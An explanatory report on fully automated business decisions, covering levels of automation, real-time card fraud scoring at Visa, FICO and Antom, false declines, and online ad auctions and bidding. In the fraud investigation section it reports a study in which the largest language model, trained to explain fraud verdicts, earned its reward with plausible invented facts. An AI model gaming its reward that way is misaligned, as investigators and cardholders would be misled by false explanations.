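# Fully Automated Business Decisions: Where They Became Standard and What Sustained Them

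## What it means to automate a decision fully

A business decision is fully automated when software makes it and carries it out before any person has looked at the individual case. When a shopper taps a card, for example, software checks whether the payment looks like fraud and returns the result while the shopper is still at the till. Software also picks the advertisement that appears on a web page, limits how many cheap seats an airline sells on a flight, places many of the orders on stock exchanges, and settles many routine insurance claims. People still build and adjust these systems and handle the awkward cases, but nobody looks at most of the individual decisions.

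*Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005) attributes firms' slow move to full automation partly to sceptical managers and worries about complexity. Earlier decision-support programs relied on a person to notice a problem and start an analysis. Companies built the newer applications into the normal flow of work, so an incoming transaction was enough to trigger a decision.

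The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. This definition fits insurance claims, which clerks used to settle, but fits online advertising poorly, because people never auctioned individual page views. This report uses "full automation" more broadly to mean that software decides a case and acts on it without prior human review, whether or not a person ever did the job.

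### What people still control

People can control individual cases, the rules and limits that apply to every case, or whether to use the system at all. Full automation removes people only from deciding individual cases.

A case study that Visa (2024) published about its fraud-scoring product shows all of this in one firm. Staff at a large financial institution in the European Union chose the product after comparing alternatives and consulting other card issuers. They also set a target for how many legitimate payments the institution was willing to flag as suspicious. The software then scored each transaction as it came in, and no one at the institution needed to judge individual payments. Visa sells the product, so its claims about the client's results deserve some caution, but this division of labour is typical.

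Setting a rule matters more than deciding a single case, because the rule determines the outcome of thousands of cases its author never sees. People can also override the system in a particular case by changing its output or one of its inputs, such as a demand forecast.

Many firms use a mixed arrangement called management by exception, in which the system handles ordinary cases and sends people only those that meet a stated condition. Often the condition is that a score or an amount passes a review threshold. The financial industry uses the term straight-through processing for handling a case from receipt to completion with no manual step.

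### Levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists usually treat automation as a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In the 2000 version, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only by exception, when its own program calls for it. At level 10 it acts without regard to people. Full automation in the sense used here starts at level 7, the lowest level at which the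 computer acts before anyone can stop it. A bank's payment system that reports only suspicious payments to staff is at level 9 for ordinary payments, and may be at level 5 for the few that wait for an analyst's approval. One system can therefore operate at different levels for different classes of cases.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described automation creating jobs with a great deal of responsibility and "very little to do". This blurs the line between levels 5 and 7, because someone who approves a thousand suggestions in a row without reading them is formally a reviewer,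 but the software is in effect acting alone.

Management by exception has a different meaning in military usage. A National Academies account of unmanned vehicles contrasts it with management by consent, where the system waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, the system notifies the operator of each decision and begins to carry it out. In a business that manages by exception, staff hear only about the cases that meet the condition for an exception.

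According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University notes the criticism that such levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". This gap matters for business decisions because two insurers can both be at level 9 while one pays for its mistakes and the other leaves its customers to bear the losses.

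Newer scales cover AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. The user may set these conditions beforehand. This is close to management by exception, and the framework lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems still to solve. At level 5 the user is an observer, with only activity logs and an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort agents by risk, with stricter governance controls at higher levels. Like a bank, a level-5 user still chooses whether to use the system but no longer controls individual cases, though unlike a bank, the user has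 no rules or limits to adjust while the agent runs.

### Conditions that might favour automation

Oliver Wyman's *Automated decision making* gives a consultancy's rule of thumb that algorithms can often take over decisions a firm makes thousands of times with the same type of data, provided that the firm keeps checking the rules against their results and sends special cases to experts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain which features of a decision matter or why. The most common candidates are latency, volume, bounded loss and fast feedback. Reversibility and who bears the losses from errors should also be considered.

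Latency is the time between the request for a decision and when the decision has to take effect. If that is too short for a person to read the case, no one can review the decision beforehand, and the firm can only automate it, allow more time or stop offering the service. Latency cannot be the only reason firms automate, because insurers automate claims that could wait for days.

Volume is the number of decisions in a given period. Visa's network processed 257.5 billion transactions in the fiscal year to September 2025, according to Electronic Payments International. If a person spent ten seconds on each one, the work would take about 715 million hours, or roughly 358,000 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Visa's case study gives an older count of 160 billion transactions a year, probably from around 2022, which would need about 222,000 person-years. Visa's annual report gives 329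 billion for fiscal 2025 because it includes Visa-branded payments that other networks processed.

Volume this large does not by itself rule out human review. If reviewers cost $20 an hour, the 444 million hours would cost about $9 billion, around a third of the $26 billion in fraud that Visa says its product prevents each year. That expense might be worthwhile if people could catch the same fraud and no cheaper method existed. But software already does the scoring, so reviewers would have to justify their wages by the additional fraud they caught. Ten seconds of a reviewer's time also costs the same whether the payment is for a coffee or a car, so volume favours automation most where each case is worth little, and much less where a firm makes a few large decisions a year.

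The timing of payments makes staffing harder still. At 160 billion a year, payments arrive at about 5,000 a second on average, so about 51,000 reviewers would have to be working at every moment, day and night. Visa also says it scores 65,000 transactions a second, which is presumably a peak or a capacity because it is thirteen times the average. A rush of that size would need 650,000 reviewers at once.

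A loss is bounded when the firm knows an upper limit on what one wrong decision, or a run of them, can cost. A limit on a single decision is easier to set, but it is not enough. If a system decides a million payments, gets one in a thousand wrong and can lose at most $100 on each error, its expected loss is at most $100,000. If the errors are independent, the actual total will usually fall within a few thousand dollars of its expected value, and the firm can treat it as an ordinary running cost. But if a faulty rule makes every decision wrong, the same $100 limit allows a loss of $100 million.

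Fast feedback means a short feedback delay, the time between a decision and learning whether it was right. It lets a firm measure its error rate and correct its rules. It also helps to bound the loss, since a fault goes on costing money until somebody notices it. If a system makes *r* decisions a second, each can lose at most *L*, and a fault runs for *d* seconds before someone stops it, the most it can cost is

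*r* × *d* × *L*.

At ten decisions a second and a limit of $100 per decision, a fault that lasts an hour can cost $3.6 million, and one that lasts thirty days can cost about $2.6 billion. The possible loss grows in proportion to the decision rate, *r*, so high volume makes both human review and unnoticed faults expensive. Automation therefore looks like a poor fit for high-volume decisions with slow feedback, even though high volume alone seems to favour it.

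A decision's reversibility is whether a firm can undo its effects, how fast, and at what cost. When decisions are easy to undo, a firm can let the software act first and fix mistakes when someone complains, so people review only the disputed cases. Card networks have a formal procedure for this, the chargeback, which returns a disputed payment to the cardholder. Most other effects are harder to reverse than a payment. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim can pay it six months later, but the patient may have gone without treatment.

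The last condition is whether the firm that automates a decision also bears the losses from errors. A firm that does has a reason to measure its errors and to withdraw a system that makes too many, so if it keeps a system for decades, that is some evidence that the system works. A firm that can pass the losses to customers or suppliers has less reason to check. Its system may last because it costs the firm little, even if it treats everyone else badly, so the system's survival is weaker evidence that it works.

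### Two kinds of error

All of this depends on what counts as an error. A system that sorts cases can flag a case that has nothing wrong with it (a false positive) or let a bad case through (a false negative). The invented counts below are for a fraud system that handles 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System refuses | 150 | 450 (false positives) | 600 |
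| System approves | 50 (false negatives) | 99,350 | 99,400 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

This system gets 99.5% of payments right. A system that approved everything would get 99.8% right and stop no fraud, so overall accuracy is close to useless when bad cases are rare. False positives are 0.45% of legitimate payments but 75% of refusals, so a buyer learns very little from either percentage unless the supplier names the denominator. In card payments, a false positive is called a false decline, meaning a legitimate payment refused as suspected fraud. A stricter system moves payments from the bottom row of the table to the top, which reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

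A bank would struggle to fill in this table for its own payments. It learns about most of the 50 missed frauds because cardholders complain. It gets no such signal about the 600 refusals, because it cannot see whether a payment that never went through would have been fraudulent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision hides some of the outcomes. Feedback can be quick and still cover only one kind of error, so a firm that tunes its rules to the complaints it receives may gradually come to refuse too often.

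### The selection problem

Card payments, advertising, airline seats, share trading and insurance claims are obvious industries to study because automation lasted in them. But studying only these industries cannot show what made it last. Even if all five had high volume and fast feedback, the automations that firms tried and later withdrew might have had them just as often, in which case those features would not explain why automation lasted. The five industries can still show that a condition is unnecessary. Fast feedback, for example, is not necessary if automation has survived for decades where feedback is slow. To learn whether a condition makes a difference, one has to compare the surviving systems with the withdrawn ones.

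Even that comparison would leave two problems. First, the conditions tend to occur together. A business with billions of transactions usually has small ones, which limits the loss on each. With so few industries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of volume from the effect of low stakes. Second, automation may itself increase volume. Nobody would hold an auction for a single page view if a person had to conduct it, so the huge number of advertising auctions is at least partly a result of automation.

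## Card payments: fraud scoring at authorization

Card payment decisions originally involved a person, and their history shows how automation can create the time limit that later seems to require it. In *Evolution of Fraud Analytics*, Horan (2014) recalls store clerks telephoning for authorization of credit card purchases. The customer could wait at the till during the call. Shoppers now expect an answer in a second or two, which leaves nobody at the bank time to read the request.

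### One purchase, from the shop to the bank and back

When someone buys a $60 pair of shoes by card, the shop's terminal or website sends an authorization request with the card number, amount, time and merchant details to the acquirer. This is the bank or payment company that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer forwards the request to a card network such as Visa, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer's software checks that the card is valid and the account has enough money or credit, assesses the risk of fraud, and sends an approval or refusal back along the same route. An approval usually only holds the $60 on the account, and the banks settle the payment later.

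Companies compute fraud scores at several points on this route. Antom, a payment platform, scores payments on the merchant's side. Visa scores each request as it crosses the network and passes the score to the issuer, which may have its own models. The analyst Trace Fooshee says in American Banker's *How Visa built out its fraud-fighting tech with machine learning* that most issuers use more than one risk model because each has different weaknesses.

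According to Visa's 2019 description of its scoring, the issuer decides whether to approve the payment, decline it, or flag it for follow-up with the cardholder. The exception is stand-in processing, described in *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), in which Visa decides for the issuer when the issuer's systems are unavailable. Visa uses a model that estimates whether the payment fits the cardholder's normal behaviour and whether it would usually be approved.

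*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) gives about 100 milliseconds as the limit for a fraud check during payment. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 250 milliseconds as the limit for Antom's whole process. Software first gathers the details of the payment, the recent histories of the user, card and device, and a summary of the user's links to other users, which Antom prepares in advance to save time. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A model then produces a score in about 47 milliseconds on average, and another program combines the score with the current rules and a cap on how many payments Antom will interfere with.

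### Mellon Bank's rules and its neural network

The earliest automatic checks were rules that bank staff wrote by hand, such as flagging any account with more than five purchases in a day. Such rules are easy to understand but use only one or two facts about the account, so they flag legitimate customers who make many purchases in one day and miss thieves who spread their purchases out.

At Mellon Bank, in the United States, fraud-detection rules flagged about 750 accounts a day and found about one fraud a week, or one for every 5,000 or more accounts flagged. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, Ghosh and Reilly (1994) tested replacing the rules with a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to combine many inputs into one score. They trained it on about 450,000 of the bank's transactions, each marked as legitimate or fraudulent. The frauds included lost,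 stolen and counterfeit cards, mail-order fraud and cards that never reached their owners.

They then ran a blind test on about 2 million later transactions that the network had not processed before. By reviewing about 50 accounts a day, a fifteenth of the old workload, the bank could have caught roughly 40% of the fraudulent transactions, far more than before.

The test was well designed. The transactions came from a later period than the training data, as they would in use, and fraud was about as rare as in real life. A network that performs well on a sample that is half fraud can still produce far too many false alarms when fraud is rare. However, Ghosh and Reilly worked for Nestor, the company that built the network, and the 40% covers only fraud that the bank eventually knew about.

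The system Mellon installed scored accounts every two hours, after the bank had authorized the payments. An analyst could block the card but could not stop the payment that raised the alarm. Suppose a thief makes five $200 purchases at half-hour intervals from 10:00, and the third one produces a high score. If the next scoring run is at 11:45 and an analyst blocks the card immediately, the bank saves only the last $200. A system that scores each payment during authorization can refuse the third purchase and everything after it, which saves $600. Real-time blocking therefore also saves the triggering payment and whatever the thief would have spent before the next run and the analyst's response.

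Real-time scoring also changes who makes the decision. When scoring ran every two hours, the software only flagged suspicious accounts, and a person could telephone the cardholder before blocking anything. In real time, the software has to refuse the payment on its own, and a false alarm embarrasses a customer at the till.

### Falcon and Visa's network score

Horan, who ran the fraud business at the software company FICO, dates modern fraud prevention to 1992, when HNC Software introduced Falcon Fraud Manager, which scored card transactions in real time. HNC, which FICO later bought, made this possible with transaction profiling. The software replaces a long payment history with a few stored numbers and updates them after every payment. For example, if the newest payment has a weight of one tenth and a cardholder's stored average purchase is $40, a $140 payment raises the average to $50.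 The software can then compare the next payment with the profile without rereading the history.

Neural networks followed in 1993, according to Horan, and later versions adjusted themselves as fraud patterns changed. In 2013 the company added lists of the merchants each cardholder uses most, to reduce false alarms. FICO's *How Fast Is Card Fraud Detected?* reports that Falcon takes 40 to 60 milliseconds per transaction and in that time performs 15,000 calculations on data such as the amount, the location, the type of terminal and the account's history.

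Horan says that American card fraud fell from about $18 for every $10,000 spent in 1992 to about $5 in 2014. He credits analytics, but he was selling it, and two years of data aren't enough to tell how much other security measures contributed.

Visa has an advantage over any single bank because its network carries payments from thousands of issuers and can detect a fraud pattern before most of them encounter it. American Banker traces Visa's scoring to 1993, when a program called the Credit Risk Identification System saved its first 15 issuers $20 million in a year. Visa renamed it Visa Advanced Authorization in 2004. By 2019, Visa reported that the system used more than 500 risk attributes and took about a millisecond per transaction. Visa's product page now lists up to 400 attributes and a time of less than a millisecond.

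In both sources, Visa also estimates how much fraud the system prevents, at $25 billion in the year to April 2019 and $30 billion in the year to June 2024. Nobody can check these amounts directly, because of the selective labels problem. Yeh and colleagues give Visa's annual volume as $15 trillion, which would make $30 billion about 20 basis points of volume. Visa said in its 2019 announcement that actual fraud was less than 10 basis points. If both claims hold for the same period, the system stops at least twice as much fraud as gets through. That is possible, but some of the refused payments must have been legitimate, and issuers' own models would have caught some of the rest.

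### Transformer models in 2025 and 2026

The newest models use the transformer, the neural-network design behind language models. They process a card's payments in order, much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. Developers can first train such a model on ordinary payment histories, for example by having it predict the next payment, and then teach it to detect fraud with far fewer payments labeled as fraud. Models given this general training are called payment foundation models.

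TREASURE is Visa's transformer model. Yeh and colleagues trained and tested it on about 6 billion transactions by 30 million cardholders between September 2020 and November 2022, reserving the final month for testing. It scored 111% better than Visa's deployed system at detecting abnormal behaviour. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 44% better than the deployed system on the same data, so much of TREASURE's gain probably comes from the transformer itself.

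The 111% improvement is hard to interpret because Visa did not disclose the metric. If the metric were the share of abnormal payments caught at a fixed number of alerts, the result could mean catching 21% instead of 10%, or 84% instead of 40%. "Abnormal" may not mean fraudulent. The test was also run entirely offline on past data, and Yeh and colleagues were still working towards full deployment when they published.

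Han and colleagues ran a much more informative experiment at Ant International, which owns Antom. From June to October 2026, they randomly assigned live transactions to three models. The first used gradient-boosted trees, an established method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and Ant refitted it periodically. The second was a neural network that Ant already used in production. The third was the new transformer, which has about 7 billion parameters, with about 1.7 billion active for any one task.

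For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without intervening. This avoided the selective labels problem, because even the payments with the highest scores went ahead, and it later became known whether they were fraudulent. The 0.5% of payments that the transformer scored highest contained 29.79% of the risky transactions, compared with 16.52% for the older neural network and 7.39% for the trees.

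From August 3, each model made real decisions and could intervene in at most one payment in 200. The chargeback rate on card payments, meaning the value of disputed payments as a share of successful ones, was 28.28% lower with the transformer than with the trees, or 26.09% lower after adjusting for differences in transaction dates. The paper's headline figure, a 37.88% lower loss rate, pools all the businesses in the experiment over the whole period, including the weeks in which no model intervened, so 26% is the safer estimate of what the decisions achieved. The transformer's pooled loss rate was 24.07% lower than the older neural network's.

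Han and colleagues counted outcomes recorded up to October 25, eleven days after the last payment in the experiment, so many disputes over payments from the final weeks had probably not arrived. All three models had the same cut-off, which limits the bias but does not remove it. Ant also ran the experiment on its own product and has not published its fraud rates.

Larger general-purpose language models have not brought the same progress, even though a single call fits comfortably within the time allowed for authorization. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a project that puts a language model into payment scoring, compared older and newer commercial models from three families, and in every family the newer model caught a smaller share of the fraud. A model's general ability is evidently a poor guide to how well it detects fraud.

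### How long the bank waits to find out

The decision takes milliseconds, but learning whether it was right can take weeks. Nguyen and colleagues measured this delay in a real fraud-detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

The delay in identifying fraud is long because banks deliberately make the check during payment lenient. Refusing a genuine payment annoys the customer, so the bank refuses only when it is fairly sure of fraud, and much of the fraud gets through. A slower system then analyses completed payments in more detail and sends alerts to a small number of investigators, who may take minutes to days to reach one. Cardholders report other frauds themselves, sometimes weeks afterwards.

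More than 90% of the compromised cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and 66% had four. The account's balance or credit limit caps the loss on any one card, but thieves often try to spend as much as they can before the bank notices.

Nguyen and colleagues made some use of the delay by training a model on the payments that came after a suspicious one as well as those before it. A first purchase in a foreign country looks suspicious, for example, but several more in the same town suggest that the cardholder is on holiday. The model detected fraud better than the usual models, which use only earlier payments, but it cannot be used at authorization because the later payments have not happened yet.

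The delay also affects how quickly a firm can notice that a model is failing. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes how Stripe, a payment processor, monitors its models using disputes and the results of identity checks, which may take 120 days or more to become available. If thieves change tactics in March, the data could fail to reveal the weakness they are exploiting until July. Pretraining reduces the number of confirmed frauds a model needs, but it does not make them arrive any sooner. For two groups of Antom's merchants, a pretrained model with a quarter of the confirmed outcomes outperformed an identical model with all of them but no pretraining.

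Banks have relied on automatic card decisions for three decades while learning about most of the mistakes days or weeks late, so feedback within seconds or hours cannot explain why the practice has lasted.

### Fraud rates

Official figures cover the fraud that gets past all these defences. In the United States, the main source is the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, a survey of debit card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish a joint report on the European Economic Area (EEA).

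| Payments | Year | Fraud, in basis points of value |
|---|---|---|
| US debit and prepaid cards | 2011 | 7.8 |
| US debit and prepaid cards | 2021 | 17.5 |
| US debit and prepaid cards | 2023 | 17.6 |
| of these, networks that traditionally used a PIN | 2023 | 6.7 |
| of these, networks that traditionally used a signature | 2023 | 17.9 |
| of these, prepaid cards | 2023 | 312.6 |
| EU/EEA cards | 2024 | 3.3 |

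American debit fraud more than doubled as a share of spending while scoring models were improving, partly because shopping moved online, where a thief needs only the card's details. Payments without the physical card grew from 9.6% of American debit transactions in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023, and they accounted for 54.3% of the fraud losses. Horan's figure of 5 basis points for 2014 seems inconsistent with the Federal Reserve's 7.8 for 2011, although he may have counted different cards or left out some losses.

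The American rate is about five times the European one, though the exact ratio means little because the American figure leaves out credit cards and smaller banks. European law also requires strong customer authentication for many payments, meaning the payer proves their identity in two ways, such as with a card and a code. The EBA finds that this remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, especially with cards. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require such checks. Foreign payments may be riskier for other reasons too, but a gap that large suggests that proof of identity matters a great deal whatever model does the scoring, so a low fraud rate is weak evidence of a good model.

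### False declines

No comparable official series exists for false declines. The Federal Reserve asks issuers about their fraud losses but not about the legitimate payments they refused, which issuers could only guess at.

Visa cites a 2018 study by Javelin Strategy & Research in which 51% of cardholders who had experienced a false decline used another card to complete the purchase at the same merchant. A bank that declines a legitimate payment may therefore lose business to a rival's card. The figure does not measure how often false declines happen, and the other 49% could have paid in cash, gone elsewhere or given up.

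Antom's experiment allows a rough calculation. The share of flagged payments that are really fraudulent is

*R* × *p* ÷ *b*,

where *R* is the share of fraud the model catches, *p* is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, and *b* is the share of payments the model flags. For the transformer *R* is 29.79% and *b* is 0.5%. Ant does not publish *p*, but in the Federal Reserve's survey about 0.12% of debit payments on the networks that traditionally used signatures were fraudulent. With that value, about 7% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent and 93% legitimate. For the older tree model, fewer than 2% would be fraudulent.

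These percentages depend on a fraud rate taken from another source, but the conclusion is fairly robust. Fraud would have to be seven times as common, at about 0.84% of payments, for half of the flagged payments to be fraudulent. An intervention might also be an extra identity check rather than a refusal, and even if every one were a refusal, the cap would limit false declines to one payment in 200. A good model can therefore decline far more honest customers than thieves while affecting very few customers overall.

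### What people still do

People write the rules that turn scores into decisions. The tools Visa sells to issuers let their staff combine Visa's risk score with more than 70 other transaction details, test rules before using them, and keep lists of cards to block or allow. A large part of this work is choosing the score at which to refuse a payment or send it to a person.

Investigators handle the alerts. They review the cardholder's history, contact the cardholder, decide whether to block the card, and record their reasons in case the customer or the police ask. Banks also routinely give investigators a random selection of payments, whatever their scores (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025, *FIA Framework*). These checks reveal frauds that the model rated as safe. Banks then use the findings to update the rules and train the next model.

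Human review of ordinary payments is too expensive even when there is time for it. Large American issuers spent an average of 4.1 cents to authorize, clear and settle a debit payment in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. Ten seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs 5.6 cents, which would more than double that cost.

Shuster and colleagues tried using a language model for the investigations. One program plans the next step, such as checking whether the cardholder has recently shopped far from home. Another writes and runs code to extract the data and chart or map it, and a third interprets the image. These steps repeat until the planning program finds nothing more worth checking. The system then writes a report and gives a verdict.

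On 500 payments, half of them fraudulent, the system's F1 score was 0.98 on one dataset and 0.99 on the other. F1 combines the share of fraud caught with the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and 1 is perfect. The balanced sample makes this result look better than it is. On the first dataset, the system wrongly flagged about 6 of the 250 legitimate payments, or 2.4%. At the same error rates, if it checked 100,000 payments of which 200 were fraudulent, it would catch about 197 frauds and wrongly flag about 2,400 legitimate payments.

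A bank would never investigate every payment, though, and Shuster and colleagues' other test was closer to practice. An existing fraud model scored about half a million payments, and the language model investigated only the 1,500 (0.3%) nearest the line between fraud and not fraud. This raised the overall F1 score by 8.7 to 8.8%. The share of fraud caught rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other.

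Both datasets were synthetic, however, and synthetic fraud can be much easier to find. Antom's transformer put 83% of the fraud in its top 0.5% of scores on IBM's artificial card data, compared with 30% on Ant's real payments. One of Shuster and colleagues' datasets also came from IBM. Their team had no fraud expert, so other language models graded the quality of the evidence. Unlike a human analyst, the system does not learn from its past cases.

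Language models can also give convincing reasons that are false. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) trained models of several sizes to detect card fraud and explain their verdicts. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got better at detection, but the pass rate of its explanations on a check for invented facts fell by 46.7 percentage points. The smaller models did far better on that check. The paper's explanation is that the largest model was fluent enough to earn its training reward with plausible inventions. An investigator who reads such an explanation might tell a cardholder about a suspicious login that never happened.

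## Online advertising: auctions for single impressions

People never sold online ads one at a time by hand, the way clerks once authorized card payments. A brand's media buyer negotiated with a website's sales staff for a block of impressions (an impression is one showing of one ad), and the two sides signed an insertion order, a contract that fixed the dates, the position on the page, the number of impressions and a price per thousand. A buyer might take 5 million impressions on a news site's sports pages in June at $8 per thousand, or $40,000. A person could read and question a deal of that size. But the price was the same whether an ad reached someone shopping for running shoes or someone who had opened the page by mistake.

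Ad exchanges sold each impression separately. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) dates real-time bidding to 2009, when Google launched the first large-scale exchange of this kind. Buyers could set a price for each visitor based on what they knew about them.

### One auction

The auction starts when someone opens a page with space for an ad. The page alerts a supply-side platform, a company that sells space for publishers. An exchange then sends a bid request to several demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers. According to *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025), a bid request can include the visitor's device identifiers, location and browsing history. Geoghegan, who works for the privacy group EPIC, objects that the losing bidders also receive this data.

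Each demand-side platform finds the campaigns that target such a visitor, scores the impression for each one and returns an ad with a price. The exchange picks the highest bid and the page loads the winner's ad. *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) gives 100 milliseconds as a typical deadline for bids. *The Second-Price Knapsack Problem* (2018) puts the time for working out the price at about 10 milliseconds, which forces bidders to use simple strategies. A bid gains no advantage by arriving well before the deadline, so bidders don't race each other as share traders do.

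Geoghegan puts the number of auctions in the United States and Europe at 178 trillion a year. That is about 5.6 million a second, and nearly 700 times the number of Visa transactions. Publishers often offer the same impression through several platforms at once, so there are far more auctions than ads.

Each impression sells for too little to justify having a person approve the bid, even without a deadline. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, studied the spending of 21 advertisers between September 2022 and January 2023. Its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) reports that they paid $123 million for 35.5 billion impressions, or about a third of a cent each. Ten seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour would cost 16 times as much.

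### What to bid

A bidder starts from what the impression is worth to the advertiser. If the advertiser values a click at $1.50 and a model predicts a 0.2% chance that this visitor will click, the impression is worth

0.002 × $1.50 = $0.003,

or $3 per thousand impressions. The result is easy to check, because a thousand such impressions should produce two clicks worth $3.

The accuracy of the prediction matters more than the arithmetic. If the model wrongly predicts 0.3%, the bidder offers $4.50 per thousand for something worth $3. Higher bids win more often, so the impressions an advertiser wins include a disproportionate number that its model overrated, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

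How much an advertiser should bid for an impression it values at $3 depends on the auction's pricing rule. Exchanges originally used second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the seller's minimum price (the floor), whichever is higher. If the bids are $3.00 and $2.20 and the floor is $1.00, the winner pays $2.20. Bidding the full $3 is the best strategy here because the advertiser never pays more than the impression is worth, and a lower bid could lose the impression without reducing the price.

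Yuan, Wang and Zhao (2013), in *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising*, studied an exchange that claimed to hold second-price auctions and found that first-price payments made up 55.4% of the total cost. This was because the exchange used a "soft floor", a threshold below which a bid could still win but the winner paid its full bid.

Exchanges began moving openly to first-price auctions in 2017, and Google followed in 2019, according to AdExchanger's *Publishers*, a column about AI in ad buying. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so an advertiser who values impressions at $3 per thousand and bids $3 gains nothing. Bidders therefore shade their bids, offering less than the impression is worth to them. Suppose a bid of $2.40 would win 70% of the time, $2.00 would win 50% and $1.60 would win 30%. The average gains per thousand impressions offered are $0.42, $0.50 and $0.42,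 so $2.00 is best. Shading requires the software to predict rivals' bids as well as the visitor's behaviour. It spread through the buying platforms within months, and publishers had to work out its effects from their price reports.

### Spending a budget through the day

Without some restraint, a bidder could spend a campaign's daily budget early in the day. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) describes two ways to pace spending. A throttling system enters only some auctions, chosen at random, while a system that modifies bids enters all of them but raises or lowers its price.

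A throttling system can reset its entry rate every hour with a simple rule:

new rate = old rate × (planned spending ÷ last hour's spending) × (last hour's requests ÷ expected requests).

Suppose a campaign has a budget of $2,400 a day and plans to spend $100 an hour. In the last hour it entered 40% of auctions and spent $125. If the software expects the same number of auctions next hour, it lowers the share it enters to 32%. If it expects twice as many, it lowers the share to 16%.

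The budget also limits this campaign's loss to $2,400 a day, however fast the software bids and however long a fault lasts. But it does not ensure that the software spends that money well.

### What people kept

Staff at advertisers and their agencies still set the budget, choose the audience and approve the ads. According to AdExchanger's *The Programmatic Auction Is Changing In Real Time*, agencies also cap how often one person sees an ad, control the pacing and write the rules for which ad to show. Many keep lists of sites to avoid (exclusion lists) or of the only sites they will buy from (inclusion lists).

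People also negotiate contracts. In a private marketplace, a publisher invites selected buyers to bid on agreed terms. Such deals made up nearly 88% of automated ad spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to ANA (2025). Software still chooses the individual impressions, but people decide beforehand who may trade with whom.

Better bidding software has barely reduced the time marketers spend adjusting campaigns by hand. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,020 marketers by DoubleVerify, which sells ad measurement. The share using outside AI bidding tools rose from 42% to 50% in a year, while time spent on manual adjustments fell by only 14 minutes, to 9 hours 58 minutes a week.

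### Whether the ad caused a sale

Clicks seem to meet the condition of fast feedback, because they arrive within seconds or minutes of the ad and the bidder can use them to correct its predictions. Purchases take longer, and *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) listed long feedback delays among the main difficulties of automated bidding.

Even after a purchase, an advertiser still needs to know whether the ad caused it, since the person who clicked might have bought the product anyway. Good targeting makes this more likely, because the software selects people who already seem about to buy.

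Search engines sell ads by automatic auction, one search at a time. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes a test of these ads at eBay. When eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine for searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, so it had mostly been paying for visitors who would have come anyway.

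eBay then switched off its Google ads for other search terms in some regions of the United States and kept them running elsewhere. The estimated return on the ads was −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%, so each dollar spent brought back about 37 cents in profit. The usual method of comparing spending with sales had put the return above 4,000%. New and infrequent customers did respond to the ads, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought regardless. A little-known shop might well do better, since fewer people would find it without the ads.

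Few advertisers can run a test that precise. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large experiments with American retailers and brokerages, with a combined $2.8 million of online advertising. Most reached millions of people, yet the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide can include both a healthy profit and a loss of half the campaign's cost.

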